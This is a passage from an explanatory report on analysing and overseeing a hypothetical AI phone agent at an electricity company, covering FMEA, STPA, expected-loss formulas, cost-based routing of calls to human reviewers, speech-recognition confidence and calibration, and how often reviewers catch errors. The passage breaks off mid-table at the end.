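Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. *Combining FMEA with DEMATEL models to solve production process problems* states the usual rule that the failure with the highest number is the most urgent.

Suppose the electricity company's team scores two failures. In one, the agent books a disconnection despite a medical monitor audible in the background. This could kill someone, it is rare, and nobody reading the transcript would notice, so it gets 10 × 2 × 9 = 180. In the other, the agent records the wrong date for a payment. The customer may incur a charge, it happens fairly often, and it is also hard to spot, so it gets 4 × 6 × 8 = 192. By the usual rule, the company should fix the payment dates first.

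Few people would accept that order. The mistake is to multiply the scores as if they were amounts. Severity scores of 10 for a death and 4 for a bank charge put the two in the right order, but they don't mean that a death is two and a half times as bad. An occurrence score of 6 might mean a hundred times as many failures as a score of 2, but it only triples the product. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, calls the risk priority number a recognised problem with FMEA, partly because it doesn't scale in proportion.

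A cut-off can do more damage than ranking failures in the wrong order. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* took forward only failures that scored 100 or more, to keep the number manageable. Other radiotherapy teams have followed up anything from the top 5% of failures to all of them. Suppose the agent never makes a customer's medical registration. Few callers ask to register, so the agent's team might score this failure 10 × 1 × 9 = 90. A cut-off of 100 would then exclude a failure that could kill somebody, because it is rare.

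Severe and irreversible harms therefore need their own rule. The electricity company could require a safeguard that acts before the harm occurs for any failure that might cause death or permanent injury, whatever the product of its scores. It would then use the product only to rank the other failures. The team should define what counts as a severity of 10 before it starts scoring. Otherwise people will learn that a 10 gets attention and give it to too many failures.

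Teams can also get detection scores wrong. A household notices at once when its power goes off, so a team might carelessly give a wrongful disconnection a detection score of 1, which would cut the product from 180 to 20. But Kandikatla and Radeljić define detectability as the chance of catching an error *before* it does harm, so the household's discovery comes too late to count.

The scores are judgements, so they depend on who gives them. In the surface-guidance study, two physicists scored the failures independently, and the team then discussed the differences until it agreed, but didn't record how large they had been. The electricity company would do better to keep the original scores. If the crew member gives "nobody mentioned the ventilator" an 8 for occurrence and the software engineer gives it a 2, one of them probably knows something the other doesn't, and a consensus score of 5 would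 hide that.

### A group of callers inside the average

Suppose the agent sometimes mishears a new address, and a final warning goes to the wrong house. The team scores this 6 × 4 × 7 = 168, below both the payment date and the medical monitor. But the occurrence score of 4 is an average over all callers. It should be 3 for most callers, which gives 6 × 3 × 7 = 126, and 8 for callers with one accent, which gives 6 × 8 × 7 = 336, the highest number on the list.

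If that group makes up a fifth of callers, the two occurrence scores average exactly 4, and the total doesn't show a problem. A difference that large is plausible because Ginjala and colleagues found that one recogniser made about five times as many word errors with Indian accents as with Canadian ones. The team should estimate occurrence for each group from test recordings, and give a failure a separate row wherever the groups differ widely. Severity can also vary. Customers who depend on medical equipment are more likely to be misheard and more likely to be harmed when that happens, and the team will miss this overlap if it averages each score before multiplying.

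### What STPA finds in "schedule disconnection"

FMEA starts from a step that fails. But in the call with the medical monitor, the software can transcribe every word correctly, the account is in arrears, and the scheduling system should accept the request because it is valid. A team that examined each part separately might find nothing wrong.

The safety researchers Leveson and Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents like this, in which every part works but the parts combine badly. The analyst looks for instructions that would be unsafe in some situation, and for information that should reach whoever gives them. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the method's handbook, which sets out four stages. Here they are for the instruction "schedule disconnection".

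**Purpose.** The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is the death or injury of a customer, and one hazard is a home without electricity where somebody depends on powered equipment.

The team draws the **control structure**, which shows who instructs whom, with instructions going down the page and feedback coming back up. The agent instructs the scheduling system, which instructs the crew, which cuts the supply. The scheduling system sends the agent confirmation that the job exists. Missing arrows on the drawing show that no feedback comes from the household between the call and Friday, and that the crew's job sheet includes nothing from the medical register.

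**Unsafe actions.** The handbook gives four ways for an instruction to be unsafe.

| How the instruction becomes unsafe | At the electricity company |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come when it should | Rarely dangerous for a disconnection, but very dangerous for its opposite, "hold disconnection" |
| It comes when it shouldn't | The agent books Friday for a home with a medical monitor |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent books the job before anyone has checked the medical register |
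| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A 14-day hold expires while the customer still needs the monitor |

The top row catches failures that never produce a tool call, such as the missing registration. The team might never have found the bottom row by asking how speech recognition goes wrong.

The team writes **loss scenarios**, which describe how each unsafe action could happen. The register might be blank because an earlier call didn't fill it in. The agent's written policy might not mention background sounds. In Mangla's tests, leading systems could identify the beep and still book the disconnection. Or the agent might assume that a blank entry means there is no medical equipment, when in fact nobody asked.

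The team writes requirements from these scenarios. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an STPA study of a care robot, lists confirmation steps, timing limits and better interfaces among the usual results, and recommends wording them so that they are testable. For the electricity company, one might read, "The scheduling system rejects a disconnection unless somebody has asked about medical equipment in the past 30 days and recorded the answer." A tester can submit a request with no recorded answer and see whether the system rejects it. This safeguard would work even when no reviewer is available.

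The control drawing also shows who is really in charge. Rismani and colleagues point out that a person may control an AI assistant in one setting but be controlled by it in another, where staff have to follow its output. If the electricity company's reviewers can approve a disconnection with one click but must write a justification every time they refuse one, the drawing should probably put the software above the reviewer.

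### Trying the methods on real systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems: a Dutch system that warns early of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian insulin-dosing algorithm for an artificial pancreas, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams. For the image generators, they interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15. For insulin, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months.

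The four stages carried over to AI with some adaptations. The first changed the most, because the losses had to include harms such as a breach of privacy as well as death and injury. The analysis found hazards that an audit of the model alone would miss. For example, the sepsis model could pass tests of accuracy and fairness, and a baby could still be harmed because a doctor trusted a wrong alert or misread a correct one. Teams also repeatedly lacked feedback from one another. Developers often trained models on data that another group had collected earlier, and had no way to ask about it. The researchers also added a cause that the original method doesn't usually consider, which is that a system's abilities can change after the analysis. If the electricity company's vendor replaces its speech model in March, the company has to revisit an analysis from January.

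This is evidence that STPA can find plausible hazards, which is weaker than evidence that it prevents harm. One researcher did the main analysis of all three systems, and she checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, not against accidents. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

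The closest thing to evidence of prevented harm comes from ordinary software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight, but the effort was small enough for a utility to manage.

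STPA has no scores for ranking which failures to fix first. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which tried STPA and FMEA on the development of image generators, notes that STPA, unlike FMEA, doesn't focus on how likely a risk is or on particular points of failure. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) calls the two methods complementary. The electricity company could use STPA to find failures, including omissions and bad timing, and an FMEA-style table to track them.

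Teams may not do the hazard analysis that would find where human review is needed. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people who worked on or taught complex engineering. Only one described a formal, tracked process at their company. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, found the methods too slow for the pace of software development, and often examined the model without the product around it. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them could make them culpable. One team left its designer out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". The sample is very small and came from the researchers' contacts. Of the 37 people they approached, 29 did not take part, and their reasons might be as informative as the interviews.

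Hospitals have more practice with these analyses, but they also struggle to complete them. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month trial in children's and adolescents' care, staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. Lack of time stopped seven of the others. In three cases, the person responsible for the process decided that it didn't need an analysis. If a company leaves this choice to the manager who wants the phone line launched, that manager is likely to decide the same.

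A finished analysis can still be wrong. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested the work of two hospital teams that had analysed the use of two antibiotics. They compared the teams' maps with what staff did on the wards, showed the results to other professionals, and compared the predicted failures with the hospital trust's incident reports. The electricity company could run similar checks by sitting with advisers for a day, showing its list to a debt charity, and reading last year's complaints about disconnections.

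### Replacing scores with probabilities

FMEA's multiplication would make more sense if the numbers stood for real quantities. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer such a version. They split the expected loss, the average loss per decision over many decisions, into three factors:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure turns into harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. Better speech recognition lowers P(F). Human review mostly lowers P(H | F, A), by stopping failures before they reach anyone.

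A runs from 0 to 1, and Srivastava and Sah set it to the highest of three ratings: how much the software decides, how hard it is for a person to override, and how slowly anyone detects a failure. Suppose a reviewer approves each disconnection, which makes the first rating 0.5, but takes so long to discover errors that the third is 0.9. Her approval lowers A only to 0.9, from the 1 it would be if the software decided alone.

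The worked example is a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures go through, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application. If human review cuts that share to 15%, the loss falls to $225. All these figures, including the reviewers' success rate, are assumptions.

The electricity company can apply the formula to the two failures that FMEA put in the wrong order. Suppose the agent misses a medical monitor in 1 of 10,000 calls, a fifth of those failures lead to serious harm, and the company values that harm at £2 million. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.2 × £2,000,000 = £40 per call. Suppose the agent also gets the payment date wrong in 1 of 100 calls, and 90% of those errors cost the customer money, £30 on average. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.9 × £30 = £0.27 per call. The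 payment date error would rank first only if the company valued the serious harm at less than £13,500.

Real units put the failures in a sensible order, but they also require someone to put a price on an injury or a death. If that price is low enough, or a cheap error is common enough, the formula will rank the cheap error above the injury or death, just as FMEA does, so the separate rule for irreversible harm is still necessary.

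The formula also rests on assumptions that don't fully fit a phone line. Srivastava and Sah treat the chance of failure as independent of automation, although they admit that a company might test a highly automated system either more or less. They also equate the chance of harm with the chance that a faulty output is carried out. A missed registration has no output to carry out, so the formula omits it unless the company counts "did nothing" as an output.

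Srivastava and Sah apply their formula to one real case, which shows how it can be misused. In 2012 a faulty trading program lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. They divide that loss by an automation level of 0.9 and a maximum exposure of $500 million, and conclude that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. A single day's loss can't show this, because the formula needs the average loss over many deployments, most of which presumably went fine. The calculation also supports oversight less strongly than their argument does. By their figures, better testing would have reduced the expected loss to $45 million, and stronger oversight would have reduced it to about $74 million.

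### Which of these numbers can the company measure?

The company can measure the chance of failure without access to the vendor's model by playing the agent test calls with known right answers, including calls from each group of customers and calls with a monitor in the background. Such checks can miss rare failures. If staff check 300 calls with an audible monitor and the agent handled every one correctly, the failure rate among such calls could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials.

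To estimate the chance that a failure becomes harm, Srivastava and Sah suggest measuring how quickly people detect errors and whether they can override them, and logging near misses, the failures that somebody caught in time. The company could place deliberately wrong disconnection orders on dummy accounts and count how many reach the crew's calendar. This would test the reviewer, her screen and the cancel button together.

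A near-miss log is less reliable by itself. Suppose it lists 12 wrongful disconnections that reviewers caught, and complaints reveal three more that they missed. A fifth appear to get past review, but the count leaves out customers who never complained, so the true share is probably higher.

Severity is the hardest to measure. For mistakes about payment dates, the company can estimate it well enough from records of refunds and compensation. For the worst harms, the company can't and shouldn't wait for enough deaths to calculate an average, so it will have to set the number as a matter of policy, and somebody will have to defend that choice.

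### The failure register

The company can now choose its review points. Suppose 400 of its 10,000 monthly calls end in a proposed disconnection. At four minutes each, a reviewer could listen to all 400 in about 27 hours a month, while listening to every call would take about 667. The natural time for this review is after the agent proposes a disconnection and before a crew is scheduled, when the recording is available and the customer still has service. The crew should make a second check at the door, because they can ask questions and see things that the recording can't capture.

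Other failures need something besides a reviewer's approval. A customer who gets her payment date by text message can correct it better than any reviewer, since only she knows which date she meant. When the agent fails to make a registration, there is no proposal to approve, so somebody has to listen to calls in which the agent took no action.

The failure register puts all this in one table. Its entries are all invented. It lists irreversible harms first, even though their products aren't the highest. The last column, for the role that must answer for each failure, is still empty.

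| Failure | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Severity × occurrence × detection | Safeguard today | Review or other safeguard to add | Accountable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection booked despite a medical monitor | No | 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 | Software checks the medical register, which may be blank | Reviewer plays the recording before booking; crew asks at the door | |
| Medical registration never made | No | 10 × 1 × 9 = 90 | None | Reviewer listens to a sample of calls with no action; agent must ask about equipment before any disconnection | |
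| "Not" lost from a refusal to be disconnected | Partly, by reconnecting | 8 × 2 × 9 = 144 | Letter before the visit | Reviewer plays the recording before booking | |
| Final warning sent to a misheard address | Yes, until the disconnection | 6 × 4 × 7 = 168 overall; 336 for one accent group | Software rejects addresses that don't exist | Agent spells the address back; monthly review of errors by group | |
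| Wrong payment date | Yes, by refund | 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 | Agent reads the date aloud | Text message to the customer; no reviewer | |

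## Which calls should be sent to a person while the system runs?

The electricity company's failure register requires a person to review every disconnection before it happens, but doesn't cover the other 9,600 calls each month. It also depends on the company paying for 400 reviews, though most of those disconnections are probably correct. A routing rule determines which calls go to a person while the system runs. The simplest kind compares the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

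### When a review is worth its cost

The rule needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the agent's decision is wrong;
- L, the loss if a wrong decision goes through;
- d, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches;
- c, the cost of a review.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. The review is worthwhile if

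c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L, which simplifies to p × d × L > c.

Suppose a review costs £4 and catches half of all errors (the next section covers how many real reviewers catch). If an ordinary wrongful disconnection costs £400 in reconnection and compensation, the company should review any disconnection with an error chance above 4 / (0.5 × 400) = 2%. A mistake in a payment plan costs only £20, so reviewing a plan saves money only when its error chance is above 4 / (0.5 × 20) = 40%.

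Reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. If a reviewer does this to a share w of correct decisions, at a cost of M each time, the rule becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × w × M.

Suppose she blocks 5% of the correct disconnections and each block adds £40 to a debt the customer can't pay. The threshold for disconnections then rises from 2% to about 3%.

### Rejecting and deferring

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace research on this trade-off to 1970 in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer. In the version that C. K. Chow analysed that year, a mistake has a penalty of 1 and a rejection, where the model declines to answer, has a smaller penalty c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2, where the model should answer only if it gives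 one of them a probability above 80%. The penalty for rejection can also vary from case to case. Under the rule stated in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the model rejects case x when its best answer has a probability of 1 − c(x) or less. The electricity company's rule is the same, with c(x) set to c / (d × L), which is 0.02 for a disconnection and 0.4 for a payment plan.

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection, however good the person who takes over the decision. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, in which the model also accounts for how well that person is likely to do. They proved that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the person's expected loss is the same on every example. In one of their illustrations, a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse,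 so the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

On the phone line, d depends on both the call and the reviewer. A reviewer who can't follow Jamaican Patois will catch few errors in Patois calls, so sending her more of them adds delay and little protection. A colleague who grew up speaking it would catch far more. A reviewer who sees only a transcript can't hear the beeping monitor, so her d for that call is zero and her review isn't worth £4 at any level of risk.

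### Where the probability comes from

The company can estimate the costs itself, but p has to come from the software. A speech recogniser such as Whisper writes a transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of the token it picks serves as the confidence score. A language model writes a tool call in the same way, so a developer may be able to read the probability of "schedule disconnection" if the vendor exposes it. Hendrickx and colleagues describe another method, which is to run several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

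None of these numbers is p, because a misheard word may not affect the decision, and the system can decide wrongly even from a correct transcript. Averaging adds to the problem because it can hide a single error that reverses the caller's meaning. *TRIDENT*, the proposed system for Caribbean emergency calls, scores a whole utterance by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and treats anything below 0.7 as unreliable. Suppose a recogniser hears "I do not want you to disconnect the supply" as "I do now want you to disconnect the supply", in an utterance of 25 tokens. If it gives "now" a probability of 30% and every other token 98%, the utterance scores 0.93, which is above the threshold.

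Confidence scores for individual words are also a weak guide to errors. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, ran nine recognisers on 90 English recordings and flagged every word that scored below a threshold. Depending on the recogniser, 41% to 55% of the flagged words were wrong, and the flags caught 36% to 64% of the errors. These figures overstate how well flagging would work on a live call. The researchers picked the best threshold for each transcript after comparing it with the correct text, which a company can't do during a call, and they had to exclude 7,489 deleted words because a missing word has no score.

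The best threshold also differed between products, averaging 0.55 for AssemblyAI's recogniser and 0.94 for Google's. A company that changes vendor and keeps its old threshold could send its reviewers far too many calls or almost none.

*Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that does not use confidence scores. It accepted a transcript of a child's conversation only if two versions of Whisper produced identical text and a language model flagged nothing odd in it. Only 2.0% of the accepted English utterances and 2.6% of the Dutch ones contained an error, compared with 32% to 53% when every transcript from the standard version was accepted. But the method accepted just 21% of the English utterances and about 40% of the Dutch, so a person would still have had to check most of them. It could also accept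 a transcript with a missing "not" if both versions of Whisper omitted the word.

### Testing whether 1% means 1%

Whatever score the company uses, it needs test calls with known right answers to find out what the score is worth. In a well-calibrated system, answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. To test this, an analyst sorts the answers into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share that were right. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the expected calibration error:

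ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, measured the calibration of a medium-sized version of Whisper as they added noise. It stayed fairly stable until the noise was clearly louder than the speech. Beyond that point, about 11% of all tokens were wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. The figure was still 5% when the speech was 5 to 10 decibels louder than the noise, which is closer to an ordinary phone call.

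The remedy was to detect tokens that were probably overconfident and lower only their scores. In the heaviest noise, this cut the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036, but it hardly improved the separation between correct and incorrect words. At the threshold where the system rejects correct words at the same rate as it accepts incorrect ones, both rates fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%. Better calibration gives the cost rule more accurate percentages, but many errors will still have the same scores as correct words.

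*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores varied with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the recogniser. A threshold set on calm test calls may therefore send too many or too few distressed callers to review.

A system can pass the overall test and still be badly calibrated for one group. Suppose the agent states an error risk of 1% for all 400 disconnections in a month, and four turn out to be wrong. The calibration looks perfect. But if 40 of the calls came from customers with one accent, and two of the four errors were among them, their true risk is 5%, against about 0.6% for everyone else. A £4 review of each of these 40 calls would prevent an average loss of £10, but none is reviewed, because the stated risk of 1% is below the 2% threshold.

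Four errors are too few to prove anything. If the true risk is 5%, there is a 13% chance that 40 calls will contain no errors. The number of speakers matters too, since a hundred calls from one customer mostly reflect that customer's voice. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that in Fair-Speech, the recordings Ginjala and colleagues used to compare ethnic groups, people aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group. The paper attributes this to poorly balanced subgroups because there is no obvious reason for it.

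Comparing groups on their average confidence can't reveal the problem in the example, where both groups have exactly the same confidence. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2022) used that measure alongside word error rate because it needs no human transcripts, which are expensive to collect for every group, and can be used on much larger collections.

Once the company knows the true risks, it can recalibrate the scores or set different thresholds. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule unreliable when the probabilities were far off, and suggested using several thresholds tied to the classes being predicted. To set thresholds by caller group instead, the company would need to know each caller's group, which raises questions of privacy and discrimination law.

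### Higher thresholds can widen the gap

A cautious manager might raise the confidence level the agent needs to decide a call and send the rest to a person. This raises average accuracy on the calls the agent keeps, but it can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested the approach on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). In one task, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered only the half of cases where it was most confident, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

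In another task, identifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the threshold rose. The models had learned shortcuts that worked for most people but gave confident wrong answers for the rest. Jones and colleagues describe the same danger in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

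None of the five tasks involved speech. The accuracy figures cover only the cases the model kept, whereas the electricity company's reviewers would decide the others. Their decisions could narrow or widen the gap, but they can't correct confident errors that never reach them. Higher thresholds helped every group when Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before applying any threshold. The electricity company can't retrain its vendor's model, so it has one more reason to compare error rates by group before buying.

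### A sound that isn't in the transcript

Even a model perfectly calibrated for every group couldn't identify the customer with the medical monitor from the transcript alone. Suppose 1,000 callers say the same words, "Go ahead and schedule the disconnection for Friday", and 10 of them have a monitor beeping behind them. The transcripts are identical, so the model can at best assign every call a 1% risk, which is correct on average. No threshold would separate the 10 from the rest, because the 2% threshold sends none of the calls to review and a 0.5% threshold would send all 1,000.

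Hendrickx and colleagues give missing information as one reason more training data doesn't always make a model more accurate. The recording does contain the beep, but most of the leading audio-native systems ignored it in Mangla's tests. If a model ignores a sound when choosing an action, that sound won't lower its confidence in the action.

### Reaching the calls that confidence misses

The first remedy is to require a review before any irreversible action, whatever the confidence score. The £400 loss left out the worst outcome, which is missing a medical monitor. In the previous section's invented figures, that costs £400,000 on average (a fifth of £2 million). If L is £400,000, the rule requires a review whenever the risk exceeds 1 in 50,000. No confidence score is accurate enough to show that a call is safer than that, so the company should review all 400 disconnections, which costs £1,600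 a month. The law requires review of some decisions in any case. Mandatory review still doesn't catch cases where the agent should have made a medical registration but didn't.

A separate detector can search every call for particular sounds. Hendrickx and colleagues say that an independent filter works with any model, and that it is clear why the filter rejected a case. Suppose medical equipment is audible in 20 of the 9,600 calls that don't end in a proposed disconnection. A detector that catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others would flag 16 real cases and about 192 false ones. Only about 1 in 13 flagged calls would be real, but the reviews would cost only £52 for each real case found. The detector should send flagged calls straight to a reviewer, because an alarm given to a language model as one more input may not affect its decision.

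Distress is harder for software to detect than a beep. *TRIDENT* cites a study in which a system recognised emotions with 63% accuracy on a standard research collection but 45.6% on real emergency calls.

Callers can also ask for a person. This catches errors that the caller notices, so it works best if the agent first reads back what it is about to do. "I'm about to book your disconnection for Friday" would alert the customer whose "not" was lost. Asking for a person works less well for callers who are confused or have someone standing over them. If callers have to ask aloud, the recogniser may also not understand the ones who most need a person. The company should let them press a key instead and count how often each group does so.

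Random sampling is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on someone suspecting a problem. A company that reviews only flagged calls learns the error rate only for those calls. For the customers with a stated risk of 1% and a true risk of 5%, a careful reviewer who listened to 300 randomly chosen calls would find about 15 errors, rather than the three expected from the scores. To get 300 calls, the company may need to sample that group more heavily than others and then correct for this when it calculates an overall error rate.

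Sampling protects few individual callers. If the agent handles 120,000 calls a year and misses a medical registration in 1 of every 1,000, it misses 120 a year. Reviewing a random 300 calls each month would find about four of the 120. The other 116 callers benefit only if somebody uses those four to change the agent.

### TRIDENT's queue for emergency calls

*TRIDENT* treats low confidence as possible evidence about the caller, whereas most routing rules treat it as a sign of trouble in the software. Many Caribbean speakers move between standard English and a creole such as Jamaican Patois. The paper cites research suggesting that keeping to standard English takes mental effort, which is hard to sustain in a crisis. A caller who normally speaks standard English at work may therefore switch towards Patois when her house floods and she most needs accurate recognition.

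The system is for disasters, when every dispatcher is busy. A caller in the queue hears a recorded request to describe the emergency and speaks for 15 to 30 seconds. The software then takes 45 to 60 seconds to calculate three scores:

- Recognition confidence is the average described above, and counts as low below 0.7.
- The content score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as urgent. A language model classifies the transcript, and a fixed formula adds points for the type of hazard, the threat to life, vulnerable people and the scale of the event. "Pickney dem trap inna di fire" (children are trapped in the fire) gets 80, and a pothole gets 10.
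- Vocal distress combines raised pitch, unsteady pitch, loudness and small irregularities in the voice, and counts as high above 0.5.

| Confidence | Content | Distress | Place in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Urgent | High | Immediate |
| High | Urgent | Low | Elevated, within one or two minutes |
| High | Not urgent | High | Monitor |
| High | Not urgent | Low | Routine |
| Low | Urgent | High | Immediate |
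| Low | Urgent | Low | Elevated |
| Low | Not urgent | High | Immediate |
| Low | Not urgent | Low | Routine, with a check of the audio |

The content score is meant for callers who sound calm in an emergency, such as an off-duty nurse reporting a serious accident. If a caller is in extreme distress, the software can skip the content score and move the call to the front of the queue after about 12 seconds. The scores only set the order in which dispatchers take calls. A dispatcher, who can listen to the recording, decides how urgent each case is, so a wrong score can delay help but doesn't prevent it.

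Nobody has tested this whole design on real emergency calls or compared its queue with the judgement of experienced dispatchers. The designers acknowledge this, and also that they chose the thresholds from earlier research, trained the recogniser on BBC Caribbean broadcasts, and had no clinical input into how the system extracts facts or orders the queue. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) found similar gaps across 44 studies of practical safeguards for machine learning. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic use.

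Under the last row of the table, a calm caller with a garbled transcript goes to the back of the queue. This is a weakness because the content score comes from that same transcript, so "not urgent" may only mean that the software didn't understand her. A separate instruction flags calls with a confidence below 0.4 for immediate human review, so the problem mainly affects calls between 0.4 and 0.7.

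The pitch formula has a similar flaw. It classifies callers as male if their pitch in the first three seconds is below 165 hertz, and as female otherwise. It then measures how far the voice rises above a typical level of 120 hertz for men or 200 for women. *TRIDENT* cites recordings in which average pitch rose from about 124 hertz to 200 in life-threatening emergencies. A man whose pitch is already 200 hertz when he starts speaking would be classed as a woman with a normal voice, and his raised pitch would add nothing to the distress score.

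### How many calls, and how long they wait

The electricity company can now count its reviews. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly calls end in a payment plan, and 1% of those have an error risk above 40%. Suppose also that 60 of the 400 disconnections have a risk above 2%. The cost rule alone would then send 80 calls a month to a person, or 0.8% of the total. The remedies raise this considerably:

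| Reason for review | Calls a month | Hours at four minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed disconnection, whatever the risk | 400 | 26.7 |
| Payment plan with a risk above 40% | 20 | 1.3 |
| Possible medical equipment on another call | 208 | 13.9 |
| Random sample of the remaining calls | 300 | 20.0 |
| Total | 928 | 61.9 |

Callers who ask for a person are extra, and go to the ordinary advisers.

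One reviewer with 140 working hours a month would be busy 44% of the time, which may look wasteful. But waiting times rise steeply as spare time disappears. If calls arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for a single reviewer gives an average wait of

(share of time busy / share of time free) × average review time.

When the reviewer is busy 44% of the time, the wait is about three minutes. It rises to 36 minutes at 90% and 76 minutes at 95%. If a price rise triples the number of calls in January, the reviewer will receive 2,784 cases but have time for only 2,100, so almost 700 will still be waiting at the end of the month.

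The company has to decide in advance what happens to each kind of case while it waits for review. A proposed disconnection should stay on hold, so the customer keeps her supply and the company carries the debt a little longer. A payment plan can go ahead, since an adviser can correct it later. The worst setting would be a timer that approves any case nobody has opened, because in the busiest month of the year it would disconnect customers without the mandatory review. An emergency line cannot safely hold a call, so it needs spare staff or a priority order like TRIDENT's.

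A full queue also makes each review more expensive, because it displaces another. If that doubles c to £8, the threshold for a payment plan rises from 40% to 80%. To apply this, the company can rank the cases that don't require review by p × d × L and take them from the top. It should record the threshold used for each call so it can later explain why similar calls went to a person in October but not in January.

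Reviewers' accuracy changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy depends on how many cases she has already handled, and sets upper and lower limits on her workload. In the cost rule, if tiredness cuts d from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold for a disconnection doubles to 4%. The rule would then send her fewer cases, although the risk to customers hasn't changed. A second reviewer or a shorter shift would be a better response.

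With several reviewers, the company can also match cases to people. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, predicted how likely each fraud analyst was to be right about each alert, then assigned alerts to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. Their method reduced that cost by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods, although the nine analysts in each team were simulated. Such systems usually learn from past decisions and then stay fixed. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) proposes learning each person's strengths as work comes in, which would suit a team with new staff.

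Alves and colleagues also warn against training the model and the routing rule together, because the model can then concentrate on the cases it will keep and do badly on those sent to reviewers. If two of the company's three reviewers are off sick, the model has to decide calls it never learned to handle.

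## Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

The cost rule for routing calls assumed that a reviewer catches half of the agent's errors. If she catches only a tenth, the electricity company pays for 400 reviews a month and still wrongly cuts off almost as many customers as it would without review. In experiments, people checking a machine's answers caught from about a quarter to about two thirds of its errors. The rate depends on how the machine presents its answer, who is checking and how often the machine is wrong.

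### Hits, misses and false alarms

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, like picking out a faint tone in noise. For a reviewer, blocking a wrong disconnection is a hit, approving one is a miss, and blocking a correct one is a false alarm.

Her results depend on how well she can tell wrong disconnections from correct ones, and on how suspicious she has to be before she blocks one. The theory separates the two. It measures her ability as

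discriminability = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The same ability can produce very different hit rates, because a reviewer who blocks more cases will get more hits and more false alarms.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a discriminability of about 1.13. Suppose the company's reviewer is equally able, and four of the month's 400 proposed disconnections are wrong. The table shows what happens as she becomes more reluctant to block a disconnection.

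| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 4 | Correct disconnections blocked, of 396 | Share of decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
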